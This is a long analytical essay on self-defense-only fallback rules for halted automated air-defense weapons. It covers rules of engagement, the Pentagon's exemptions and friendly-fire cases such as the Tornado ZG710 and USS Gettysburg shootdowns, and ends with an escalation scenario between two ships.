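States disagree about what to do in cases of doubt. Article 52(3) of the Protocol requires a presumption that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not helping the enemy's military action. According to Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol*, the United States holds that no such legal presumption exists. In its view, commanders must decide in good faith on the information they have, and may not attack on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". A halted weapon that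 fires at every unidentified track would be hard to defend under either view.

When the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the Protocol, they objected that the presumption would cover almost any object except weapons and similar things that are military in the narrowest sense. Their objection also shows why missiles are the easy case. A missile in flight has no normal civilian use, so the presumption does not arise once a crew knows that a track is a missile. For an aircraft, a truck or a boat, doubt about its use can remain even if the sensors identify it perfectly.

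The distinction between defensive and offensive fire is separate from a state's right of self-defense under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which concerns whether a country may use force at all. A country that is lawfully defending itself may invade the attacker's territory, which is offensive in the ordinary sense. A ship's crew taking part in an illegal invasion may shoot down a missile aimed at their ship, but that defensive act does not make the invasion lawful. The same rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each shot in both cases.

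Soldiers often confuse defensive and offensive fire. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) argues that many American troops and military lawyers deploy with a dated and incomplete understanding of individual self-defense. It partly blames imprecise rules of engagement, which have led many to believe that self-defense is the legal basis for using force in an armed conflict. In a war, the law allows soldiers to attack enemy forces that pose no immediate threat. Restricting a halted weapon to self-defense is therefore usually a policy choice, stricter than the law requires, and a commander can define self-defense narrowly.

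### Hostile act and hostile intent

American forces use two terms from *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2005), which the Air Force still cited in 2025, to decide whether they may fire in self-defense. A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. *Hostile intent* is the threat of an imminent use of force against them. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, meant to stop American forces from carrying out their mission. Parts of the rules are secret, but the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference book for Army lawyers, reprints unclassified extracts.

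A machine can identify many hostile acts, using radar to detect a missile launch or a microphone to locate a gunshot. It still has to work out who fired and at whom, which is difficult when several groups are shooting in the same valley.

Hostile intent is much harder to turn into code. Under the standing rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and the person deciding has to weigh all the facts and circumstances known at the time. Suppose a small boat heads for the imagined ship at 30 knots. It might be carrying explosives, or it might belong to a fisherman hurrying to save his nets. An officer can consider whether the boat answered the radio, whether a similar boat did the same thing yesterday, whether people on deck are waving, and whether intelligence staff expect an attack. Designers could program some of this, but they would have to decide how much weight to give each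 fact. They would have few real attacks to test those weights against, and an enemy who learned the weights could behave like a fisherman.

The standing rules also call for a warning and a chance to withdraw when time and circumstances permit. A machine could broadcast a warning, but it would then have to tell whether the target was complying. A boat that slows down may be obeying or having engine trouble, and a pilot who turns away may be leaving or lining up for another pass.

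Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, American troops may engage its members without waiting for a hostile act or hostile intent. In a war, a fallback that lets a weapon fire at anything the rules of engagement allow could therefore amount to no restriction. The order has to limit the weapon to firing in response to an attack, even against a declared enemy.

A narrow rule can also put people at risk. Gaston (2017) found that most European countries base soldiers' self-defense on domestic law and tend to define it much more narrowly than the United States does. This can limit how soldiers respond to ambiguous or indirect threats, including threats to civilians they are supposed to protect. One British soldier told Gaston that it meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Separate rules of engagement can only partly make up for this, and in Afghanistan they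 were often unavailable to the troops. A machine that guards people under a narrow rule exposes them to the same danger.

### The Pentagon's exemption for defensive weapons

The Department of Defense exempts some supervised defensive weapons from approval by senior officials. Just Security reads the Department's directive as meaning that the United States does not currently authorize any offensive fully autonomous weapons, although the Department has not said so directly. The exemption for weapons that protect people is narrow. Such a weapon must fire only at equipment (*materiel* targets), guard an occupied base or a crewed platform, and be used for local defense. It must be meant to intercept attempted attacks that are *time-critical*, leaving little time to react, or numerous enough that they could saturate the defense.

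These conditions leave some room for interpretation. Equipment includes aircraft, so an exempt weapon could target more than missiles, and shooting down a crewed aircraft would kill the people inside. The 2012 version excluded "selecting humans as targets", and the current one has a similar restriction, requiring the target to be equipment. "Local" is also broader than it appears. The Department allows networked defense, so a launcher many kilometers from the base it protects could qualify. But a strike on a truck that has not yet fired would be hard to describe as intercepting an attempted attack.

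The separate exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels has fewer conditions and does not mention local defense, interception, or time-critical or saturation attacks. Under a literal reading, a weapon that protects a drone boat could destroy a launcher on shore that has not yet fired and still avoid senior review, whereas one that protects sailors probably could not. It is odd to restrict a weapon less when it protects a machine than when it protects people, and the Department does not explain the difference. The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply to both.

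Commanders may not use or modify a weapon in ways that fall outside these exemptions without specific approval. If a ship's gun is exempt because it intercepts attacks on the crew, engineers could not assume that the exemption also covers a fallback that lets the gun strike launchers ashore while it waits for re-approval. They would need senior approval, or a waiver from the Deputy Secretary of Defense for an urgent military need.

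The exemptions have probably mattered a great deal. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the Department had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or officials had waived it. But a machine could not use the exemptions as a rule for a particular track, because they describe what a weapon is for, and two weapons built for the same purpose can fire at very different things.

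### Five rules a machine could check

Suppose an air base lies beside a civilian runway. After a halt, its guns and interceptors may fire only in self-defense, and the commander is choosing among five rules that rely on measurements instead of judgments about intent. The base's sensors detect a cruise missile 4 km away, an airliner coming in to land, a small drone 8 km away whose camera is being used to direct artillery fire at the base, and a rocket launcher 20 km away that has fired once and is reloading. Assume the sensors identify everything correctly.

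| Rule: fire only... | Cruise missile | Airliner | Spotter drone | Rocket launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at munitions in flight | Fires | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| at tracks heading for the base | Fires | Fires | Holds | Holds |
| at tracks within 5 km | Fires | Fires once it is inside | Holds | Holds |
| after the enemy has fired | Fires if a sensor saw the launch | Depends on the targets the rule then allows | Fires, if the rule covers spotters | Fires |
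| with a gun that reaches 2 km | Fires late | Fires once it is in reach | Cannot reach it | Cannot reach it |

A rule that allows fire only at munitions would let the weapon shoot at the missile but not the airliner. It works best against rockets and shells. A shell has no engine, so it follows a curve that a computer can extend to find where it will land, and no airliner flies such a curve. Cruise missiles are harder to recognize because they fly level like small aircraft. In 2003 a Patriot system mistook a returning British Tornado jet for a missile, and the crew shot it down. The rule also prevents the weapon from firing at the spotter drone, even while the drone is directing shells at the base.

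Holding fire is riskier when the attacker is a bomber. If the base waits until the bomber has released eight missiles, it has to stop eight targets instead of one. If the defense can engage all eight and each has a 9% chance of getting through, as in the two-shot example, the chance that at least one gets through is 53%.

To identify tracks heading for the base, the software assumes that each track will continue in a straight line and calculates how close it will pass. A track at distance D whose course is θ degrees away from a direct line to the base will miss by D × sin θ. If the limit is 500 meters, the weapon does not react to a missile crossing toward a town 10 km away, which is right if the order covers only the base.

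The airliner meets the limit easily. Aircraft usually descend toward a runway at about 3 degrees, so the airliner is on course to pass about 50 meters above a gun that stands under the approach path 1 km before the touchdown point. The commander could add a minimum speed of 100 meters per second to exclude the airliner, which lands at about 70. But the attack drones in the earlier examples fly at 50, so the gun would ignore them too.

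An attacker's missile can also take an indirect course. A missile 20 km away that flies 15 degrees off the direct line appears set to miss by more than 5 km. If it is supersonic and turns toward the base at 8 km, the defenders have 10 seconds left. Also, a measurement error of 2 degrees at 20 km shifts the predicted miss distance by about 700 meters.

Air bases already use a version of a fixed-radius rule. A *base defense zone* is an area of airspace that extends no farther than the base's short-range weapons can reach. Pilots have to follow set procedures to enter it, leave it and identify themselves. The zone works because these procedures let harmless pilots show that they are harmless, whereas a weapon that relied on the radius alone would fire at an airliner that entered it. Even then, a pilot with a broken radio or a wrong map may enter without following the procedures.

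The Federal Aviation Administration has closed the airspace over two American submarine bases, at Kings Bay and Bangor. An aircraft that enters it alerts the guards, who decide what to do. A halted weapon's radius could likewise serve as an alarm that summons a person.

A larger circle gives the weapon time for more shots, but more harmless aircraft will fly through it. With the supersonic missile and interceptor from the earlier example, a 5 km radius leaves time for only one shot if the weapon is already tracking the missile and launches as soon as the missile enters the circle. Two shots, with the second hitting at least 1 km from the base, require a radius of about 11 km, which covers almost five times the area.

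**A rule could allow the weapon to fire only after the enemy has fired.** A machine can usually tell whether someone has shot at it, and in peacetime this rule protects airliners and fishermen very well. It fails when the enemy's first shot is the whole attack. It also permits firing without identifying a target. If a rocket lands on the base, the rule might let the weapon fire at the next thing that flies past, which could be an airliner. The rule needs to limit fire to whatever is attacking.

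A rule that limits fire to the attacker still allows fire at the launcher. Radar can trace a rocket's path back to its launch point, but if the base takes a minute to respond, a truck driving at 60 km/h can be 1 km away. A machine that shoots at the launch point will hit whatever is there now. Destroying a truck that has stayed to reload may prevent the next rocket, but destroying one that has run out of rockets and is about to leave is closer to punishment. American standing rules allow forces to pursue an attacker who continues to act or threaten, but radar cannot show whether a stationary truck is still a threat. The rule also needs a time limit, because otherwise one rocket in March could justify a strike in June.

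**Weapons of short reach.** If the halted system can use only a gun that reaches 2 km, it cannot strike the launcher. This is the only one of the five rules that depends on hardware instead of a measurement, so a classification error cannot defeat it. But it does not protect the airliner, which flies straight over the gun, and bullets that miss will come down somewhere, possibly beyond the gun's effective range. The rule also assumes that the weapon does not move. A short-range gun on a drone boat that sails into an enemy harbor can attack ships at their moorings.

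### Combining the rules

Commanders can require several conditions at once, which reduces mistaken fire but also misses more attackers. Suppose three rules each wrongly permit fire at 2% of harmless tracks and correctly permit it at 95% of attackers. If their errors were independent, requiring all three would permit fire at 8 harmless tracks in a million and at 86% of attackers.

A rule might let the weapon fire only at an object that is heading for the base, inside a set radius and within reach of the gun, but these conditions tend to fail together. An airliner on its way to the runway meets the first two and soon meets the third, so adding the second and third barely protects it. A condition that fails for a different reason helps more, such as requiring that the object be identified as a munition or be outside the published landing path. But a landing path that no weapon may fire into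 is an obvious route for an enemy drone, so the base would need a person watching it.

The spotter drone is a harder problem, because four of the five rules don't cover it and combining them cannot help. The U.S. Army plans for such threats with a *keep-out range*, the distance from a defended place at which shooting down an attacker stops it from carrying out its mission. For reconnaissance aircraft, this distance is far enough out that they can't see the place. A halted weapon that enforced that range by itself would shoot at aircraft because of what they might see. This may be good air defense, but the weapon would no longer be responding to an attack that a machine can observe.

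### Where the line holds

Supporters of letting a halted weapon defend itself can make a strong case for narrow point defense against munitions. A shell or missile in flight has nobody aboard who could be killed or decide to turn back. Its path shows roughly what it will hit, and shooting it down a few kilometers from the base takes no territory and destroys no enemy unit. If the weapon misjudges where a shell will land, the result is usually wasted ammunition and some falling debris. Telling this kind of fire from an attack on enemy forces doesn't require judging anyone's intentions.

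Shooting down rockets can still support an offensive. If a gun protects an artillery battery that is shelling a town, every rocket it stops helps keep the battery in action. But that is an argument about how commanders use the battery. A rule for a halted gun only has to ensure that the gun itself doesn't start new attacks on people, and shooting down a rocket is not such an attack.

The critics' objection is much stronger for aircraft, people and launchers. An aircraft flying toward a base may be attacking, scouting, lost or landing, and a man running toward a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing from someone else. Almost any enemy launcher will fire again eventually, so a rule that permits strikes on launchers "about to fire" can justify attacking all of them. The enemy is also unlikely to see such strikes as defensive and may escalate in response.

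Political pressure can also widen the rule. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Defense Secretary had told officials to record any delay or denial of requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". It is reasonable to count the risk of not firing, as in the break-even calculation. But if officials have to report only that risk, they have a reason to call doubtful shots defensive.

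New weapons are making it harder to tell what counts as a munition. Roadrunner-M can either strike or fly home, and Corsair drone boats have served both as rescue craft and as one-way weapons. A small drone carrying a camera may look the same on radar as one carrying explosives. So a rule based on whether the target is a munition works for shells, rockets and fast missiles, but whether a slow drone or boat is a munition increasingly depends on what it is carrying.

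For a base like the one in the example, the commander could let the halted weapon fire by itself at shells, rockets and fast missiles headed for the base, and leave all other targets to a person. More slow drones would then get through when that person was overloaded. If drones are the main threat, the commander might let the guns engage them too, but only after closing the runway and warning friendly pilots to stay away.

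## How has self-defense-only fire worked in combat?

Self-defense rules have let crews stop many real attacks, but crews following them have also shot at their own side's aircraft. In the best-documented mistakes, the crew mistook a friendly jet for a missile, so even a rule that allowed fire only at incoming missiles would have permitted the shot. None of these crews was waiting for re-approval after a halt, but a halted weapon limited to self-defense would have to make the same judgment about who is attacking.

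### The loss of Tornado ZG710

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado GR4A. The crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly. Their jet was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the inquiry by a Royal Air Force board, which had the jet's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American personnel.

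The battery's main task was to protect ground troops from missiles, but its rules of engagement also let it fire in self-defense. One threat to the battery was the *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radar transmissions. A Patriot crew that sees one coming has reason to think its own battery is the target.

The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. They had no data link to show them what other units knew about nearby aircraft. The board thought the missing equipment might also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, one of the two *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signals that coalition aircraft used in Iraq. In IFF, a unit sends a coded radio challenge and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically. The battery could still send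 challenges in Mode 4, the encrypted signal.

When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for such a missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no answer because the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The cockpit did not warn of every IFF fault, so the Tornado's crew did not know that the Patriot could not identify them as friendly.

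The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal (2004), and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. They fired one interceptor, which hit the Tornado at an altitude of about 5.5 km.

Some accounts date the loss to 22 March and others to 23 March, and both are right. The RAF confirms that the interceptor hit at 23:48 Greenwich time on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait.

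The sources also seem to disagree about how long the engagement lasted. The board says the crew had about a minute to decide, and FlightGlobal says slightly less. The Cove says three minutes passed between the computer's classification and the jet's destruction. That period includes the interceptor's flight, but FlightGlobal puts the engagement at a range of 25 km, which an interceptor averaging 1,000 meters per second would cover in 25 seconds. More than a minute remains unexplained, and The Cove cites no source for its figure. The board's figure is better supported, and it is the one that matters for a fallback because it is the time a person had to intervene.

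### What the inquiries found

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. It found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and nobody was charged or disciplined.

The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it listed those rules among eight contributory factors. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were "not sufficiently robust" to keep a friendly aircraft without working IFF from being classified as an anti-radiation missile.

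The board also thought Patriot's classification criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Army had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them very broad. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that Patriot's targeting was "so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria".

The crew's own check added little to the computer's conclusion. Patriot already treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so a second missing reply from the same broken equipment was not new evidence. The other Tornado could have provided better evidence. According to The Cove, its IFF was working, and a crew that knew the two jets were flying together would have been more likely to overrule the computer. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and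 their training had covered generic threats but not false alarms.

Several mistakes happened before the Tornado reached Kuwait. Ground crew had tested only the jet's Mode 4 equipment, and there is no firm evidence that it answered any IFF challenge during the mission. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but a crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure. The planners of the return route had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a controller after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of failure.

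MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that Theodore Postol, a missile defense critic at MIT, suggested instead that radars in neighboring batteries had interfered with each other and created false targets. For the Tornado, the board's explanation is stronger because the board had the jet's recorded flight path and could compare it with the criteria in the computer.

The Cove reports that the battery was under *weapons tight* and recommends reviewing the status of any unit that is cut off from the wider air picture. A stricter status would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew fired in self-defense. Even *weapons hold*, the status closest to a self-defense-only fallback, permits that.

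### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

Within days of the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 flying near Najaf in Iraq. The pilot fired a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, which destroyed the radar's antenna. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from Trench Art's blog post *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war.

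The Air Force maintained that the pilot had not known the radar was American, and MIT Technology Review reports that he took it for an enemy missile system. Another pilot was less apologetic, telling Trench Art's source that the Patriots had been locking onto pilots' aircraft "on a regular basis" and that the Army now had one fewer radar to do it with.

FlightGlobal dates the exchange to 25 March, while Trench Art places it one day after the Tornado's loss, which it dates to 23 March. Without an official report, the evidence only narrows the date to 24 or 25 March.

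These accounts omit the pilot's rules of engagement and how long he had to decide. A radar lock is a sign of hostile intent rather than an attack, since a radar can track an aircraft without a missile being launched. The pilot knew a radar was targeting him but apparently had no reliable way to tell whose it was. A Patriot crew watching the HARM approach would have been entitled to fire at it, and this time the computer's label would have been correct.

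Other pilots reacted to the same threat without shooting. According to Lambeth, when Patriot radars locked onto them, more than a few pilots made evasive turns and dropped chaff, strips of material that confuse radar. They also asked controllers on radar planes to have the battery break its lock. They could do this only because they suspected the radar was friendly and they could reach someone who could call the battery. A halted machine with a dead link would have neither advantage.

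### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one US Navy jet in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The cruiser was responsible for defending the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and the ships around it from air attack. The carrier had just launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Navy expected.

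The two Super Hornets were returning to the carrier. The Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. They first tagged the jets as "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, the ship fired two SM-2 interceptors, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The two people in the first jet saw the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet and fell into the sea. The ship's crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

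Much of the equipment that should have identified the jets was faulty. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment, and the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. Link 16, the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that its own helicopter could land. The radar plane overhead also had radar problems.

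Here, unlike in the Tornado case, investigators held the crew partly responsible. They found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. A Navy officer told reporters that key members of the crew had not carried out steps that would have prevented the shots. The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, about a month later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning that people around the captain did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. It cites a lack of joint training as well. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

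The crew fired at what they took for missiles attacking the group, which counts as self-defense in the broad American sense of defending one's unit. The Navy's public summary does not give the rules of engagement in force, and how much time the crew thought they had is not public either.

The incident shows that a crew may be slow to order a halt even after clear signs of a mistake. At 11:25 a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on a track that the group had labeled a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who supervised the watch, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

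The second jet's crew saw the first missile explode before they saw the next one leave the cruiser. In theory, an order to hold fire between those two events could have prevented the second launch, but someone would have had to recognize the mistake and give the order in well under a minute. A slightly later order might still have diverted the second missile, if the cruiser's crew could control it in flight. An order after five minutes would have been too late for either jet, but it would have protected the next aircraft.

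A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected surface ships across the board, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting problems in Aegis, the combat system these ships use. A fallback for the cruiser Gettysburg alone would therefore have left out other affected ships.

### Kuwait and the Vincennes

Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed the mistake, which happened while Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected and survived. In September the Congressional Research Service still counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo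 amigo* (2026).

*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, rather than a missile battery, as the term "air defenses" could suggest. The article cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. US Central Command declined to comment while its investigation was under way, and no findings appear to be public. If a pilot fired the missiles, the case shows that people also misidentify friendly aircraft during a raid. It would be wrong to use it as evidence about automated batteries until investigators publish what the Kuwaiti crew saw and what rules they had.

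In the best-known older case, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data from their ship's system and shot down an airliner. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack, and the captain fired in self-defense about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigators found that the ship's system had shown the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. Better data would not have been enough, because the crew expected an attack.

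### Attacks that the defenses stopped

Self-defense rules have also worked many times under pressure. The Houthis had tried to engage US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to a chart in the Gettysburg investigation described by Air Force Times. A Navy officer told reporters that more than 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting. The Navy has not reported a hit on any of its warships during that campaign.

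The USS Carney's defense against ballistic missiles and the USS Gravely's use of its Phalanx gun were among the defenses that left very little time. The Gravely's shot is the best evidence that a gun can save a ship when longer-range interceptors have failed or there is no time left to use them, but it is a single event, and the reported distance is unconfirmed.

The count of 200 attempts is a poor measure of how well the rule worked. It probably includes drones and missiles that would have missed anyway, and others that aircraft shot down far from any ship. It also does not show how often crews fired at once and how often they waited. If a ship destroys a drone, the result looks the same whether the crew identified the drone carefully or fired at everything.

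Ships also maneuvered to defend themselves. On 28 April 2025 the Truman turned sharply to evade an incoming ballistic missile, and a Super Hornet and the tractor towing it went overboard from the hangar. U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributed the loss mainly to a failed aircraft brake, but evasive turns can damage a ship's own equipment, and a captain who cannot fire may have to rely on them more.

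Patriot's successes in 2003 are better documented. McCarthy's 2013 master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, summarizes the findings of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board found that Patriot successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under its protection, and that none killed anyone or caused damage. MIT Technology Review gives the board's count as eight missiles shot down and possibly a ninth. The battery that shot down the Tornado had been part of this success only a day earlier, with the same crew training and software.

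Success counts can also be too high. After the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon that their Patriot system had intercepted 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles. A congressional panel concluded in 1992 that it had brought down at most four of 47. The crews had seen explosions in the sky, but an explosion near a missile does not prove that the warhead was destroyed. Later claims of near-perfect interception deserve some caution until somebody has checked the wreckage.

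### Why the record gives no error rate

Hawley counts two fratricides among Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in 2003. These were the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that Patriots shot down on 2 April. His total appears to combine the two jets with nine ballistic missiles. If so, "ballistic missile engagements" is a loose label, since the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, but the count is clear.

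Patriot's error rate depends on what one counts, so two in 11, or 18%, is only one measure of it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and more than 60 Patriot units monitored the airspace. The Defense Science Board estimated that these units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. The table uses one million as a cautious round number.

| What one counts | Total | Friendly aircraft shot down | Rate |
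|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 2 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Observations of friendly aircraft | 1 million (assumed) | 2 | 1 in 500,000 |

The first row helps a commander judge whether to trust a Patriot crew's decision to fire, and the second helps a pilot judge the risk of flying home. Both are correct for the same war, but they differ so much because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy ones by about 4,000 to one, according to the Defense Science Board.

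A very accurate system would also have made mistakes under those conditions. If the software had correctly labeled all nine real missiles and wrongly labeled one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missile labels. Nearly a third of its missile labels would then have been wrong, and a crew trained to trust them would have had no way to tell which ones.

Even the 18% is uncertain. If each engagement were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for two mistakes in 11 would run from about 2% to 52%. The engagements were not independent, because all the units used similar software and training in the same month, so the real uncertainty is larger. The same equipment would also produce a different rate in a future war with more enemy missiles and fewer friendly aircraft.

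Crews rarely report near misses unless something goes wrong, which makes the errors look rarer than they are. The public knows that the Gettysburg targeted a third Super Hornet because investigators were already examining the loss of the first. Lambeth writes that "more than a few" pilots talked their way out of a Patriot lock in 2003, but gives no number. Hawley mentions several anecdotes of "close calls" from 1991, when crews first used Patriot's automatic mode in combat. The Register (2004) quotes someone who remembered a Raytheon representative bursting in and shouting "Don't shoot!" That story may well be true, but it can't be used to calculate how often near misses happen.

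Hawley thinks the Army wrongly treated the close calls of 1991 as successes because no friendly aircraft had been lost. As a result, it became complacent and trusted the automatic mode too much, and the problem stayed hidden for 12 years.

Successes are also missing from the record, especially those in which a crew correctly held fire. When a crew sees a strange track, waits 20 seconds and recognizes an airliner, there is no wreckage and usually no investigation. Navies also keep details of successful interceptions secret so enemies do not learn how far away a ship can detect a missile or how many interceptors it uses. The military could fill some of these gaps by having its systems log every track that met the criteria for fire, including those the crew did not shoot at. Investigators could then count how often the software was wrong, instead of only how often a mistake killed someone.

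### Which mistakes a tighter rule would have prevented

In the Tornado case, the crew followed the self-defense rule but were wrong about who was attacking. The Gettysburg's crew made the same kind of mistake, although they also failed to follow some procedures. A tighter rule helps only if it excludes what the crew believes it sees. For example, the narrowest rule that a machine can check allows fire only at munitions in flight, and it would not stop a crew that mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

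| Case | What the crew took the target for | Would "munitions only" have prevented the shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado ZG710, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | No |
| Patriot radar near Najaf, 2003 | Enemy air defense radar | Yes |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missiles | No |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Fighter jet | Yes |
| Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Unknown |

The rule also would not have protected the Navy F/A-18 in 2003, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile, or Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which Iran shot down in 2020 after an operator, by Iran's account, mistook it for a cruise missile. A rule about the type of target therefore protects a friendly aircraft whose intentions the crew misjudges, but not one that the software or the crew misidentifies as a missile.

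In the two cases where the rule would have worked, it would also have added risk. If the Vincennes had really faced an F-14, a munitions-only rule would have made the ship wait until the fighter released a weapon. An F-16 pilot under the same rule would have had to evade a radar lock without attacking the radar, and an enemy battery could then have fired first. The pilots who called for help instead of shooting accepted that risk, and so avoided attacking radars that turned out to be friendly.

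For the Tornado, better classification criteria would have helped more than narrower permission to fire. The board wanted criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. An aircraft would then have been less likely to be classified as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew could still have fired at a real one. Tighter criteria could miss a missile that nobody knew the enemy had, so a commander who adopts them has to trust the intelligence.

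Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado too. The board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed, but it did not publish an estimate of how long that would have taken. A real anti-radiation missile at 800 meters per second would have covered 25 km in about 31 seconds. With the same simplified interceptor as in the earlier ship example, a crew that was ready to launch but waited 15 seconds could still have intercepted the missile about 7 km away. If that shot missed, a second would have met it about 1.5 km away. A 15-second wait therefore reduces safety but still leaves time for a defense. The crew could also have switched off the radar, whose signal an anti-radiation missile follows, though some of these missiles can continue toward the radar's last position. With its radar off, the battery could not have protected the troops from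 ballistic missiles.

A graded fallback could include such a wait, but waiting helps only if new evidence can arrive while there is still time to fire effectively. In the Tornado case, the track's movement would have provided that evidence. On the Gettysburg, a call to the carrier could have confirmed that the two jets were still on their way home, even with the IFF and the data link not working.

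The fallback should also account for missing or failing equipment. The Patriot battery had lost its data link and lacked one set of IFF codes, and the cruiser's IFF was failing without the watch team knowing. Both crews still treated a missing friendly reply as evidence that an aircraft was hostile. A machine could be programmed to give a missing reply no weight when its own IFF has recently failed to identify aircraft known to be friendly. This check might have detected the cruiser's fault, but not the fault in the Tornado, because the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working.

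## Can two sides that fire only in self-defense still escalate?

Two forces that fire only in self-defense can still end up in a battle, even if their sensors identify everything correctly and both systems follow their orders. This can happen when one side's list of attacks includes an act that the other side considers defensive. By contrast, the shots at friendly jets in Kuwait and the Red Sea all began with a misidentified target.

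### How the loop works

Suppose patrol ships from two neighboring countries are 15 km apart in waters that both countries claim. The countries are not at war. Both captains have halted their automatic defenses after false alarms, and until a human re-approves them, each system may fire only in self-defense. The orders define self-defense broadly. They let the system defend the ship's drones as well as the ship, treat a radar lock as a sign of hostile intent, and fire back at whoever attacked.

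| Time | What happens | How the acting ship classifies it | How the other ship classifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The northern ship's camera drone comes within 2 km of the southern ship | Routine surveillance | Possible attack |
| 5 seconds | The southern ship locks its radar onto the drone | Preparation for self-defense | Hostile intent |
| 10 seconds | The southern ship's gun shoots the drone down | Self-defense | Attack on northern forces |
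| 15 seconds | The northern ship fires a missile at the southern ship | Self-defense | Attack on a crewed ship |
| 20 seconds | The southern ship fires an interceptor at the missile and a missile at the northern ship | Self-defense | Attack with two missiles |
| 25 seconds | The northern ship fires two interceptors and two more missiles | Self-defense | A larger attack |

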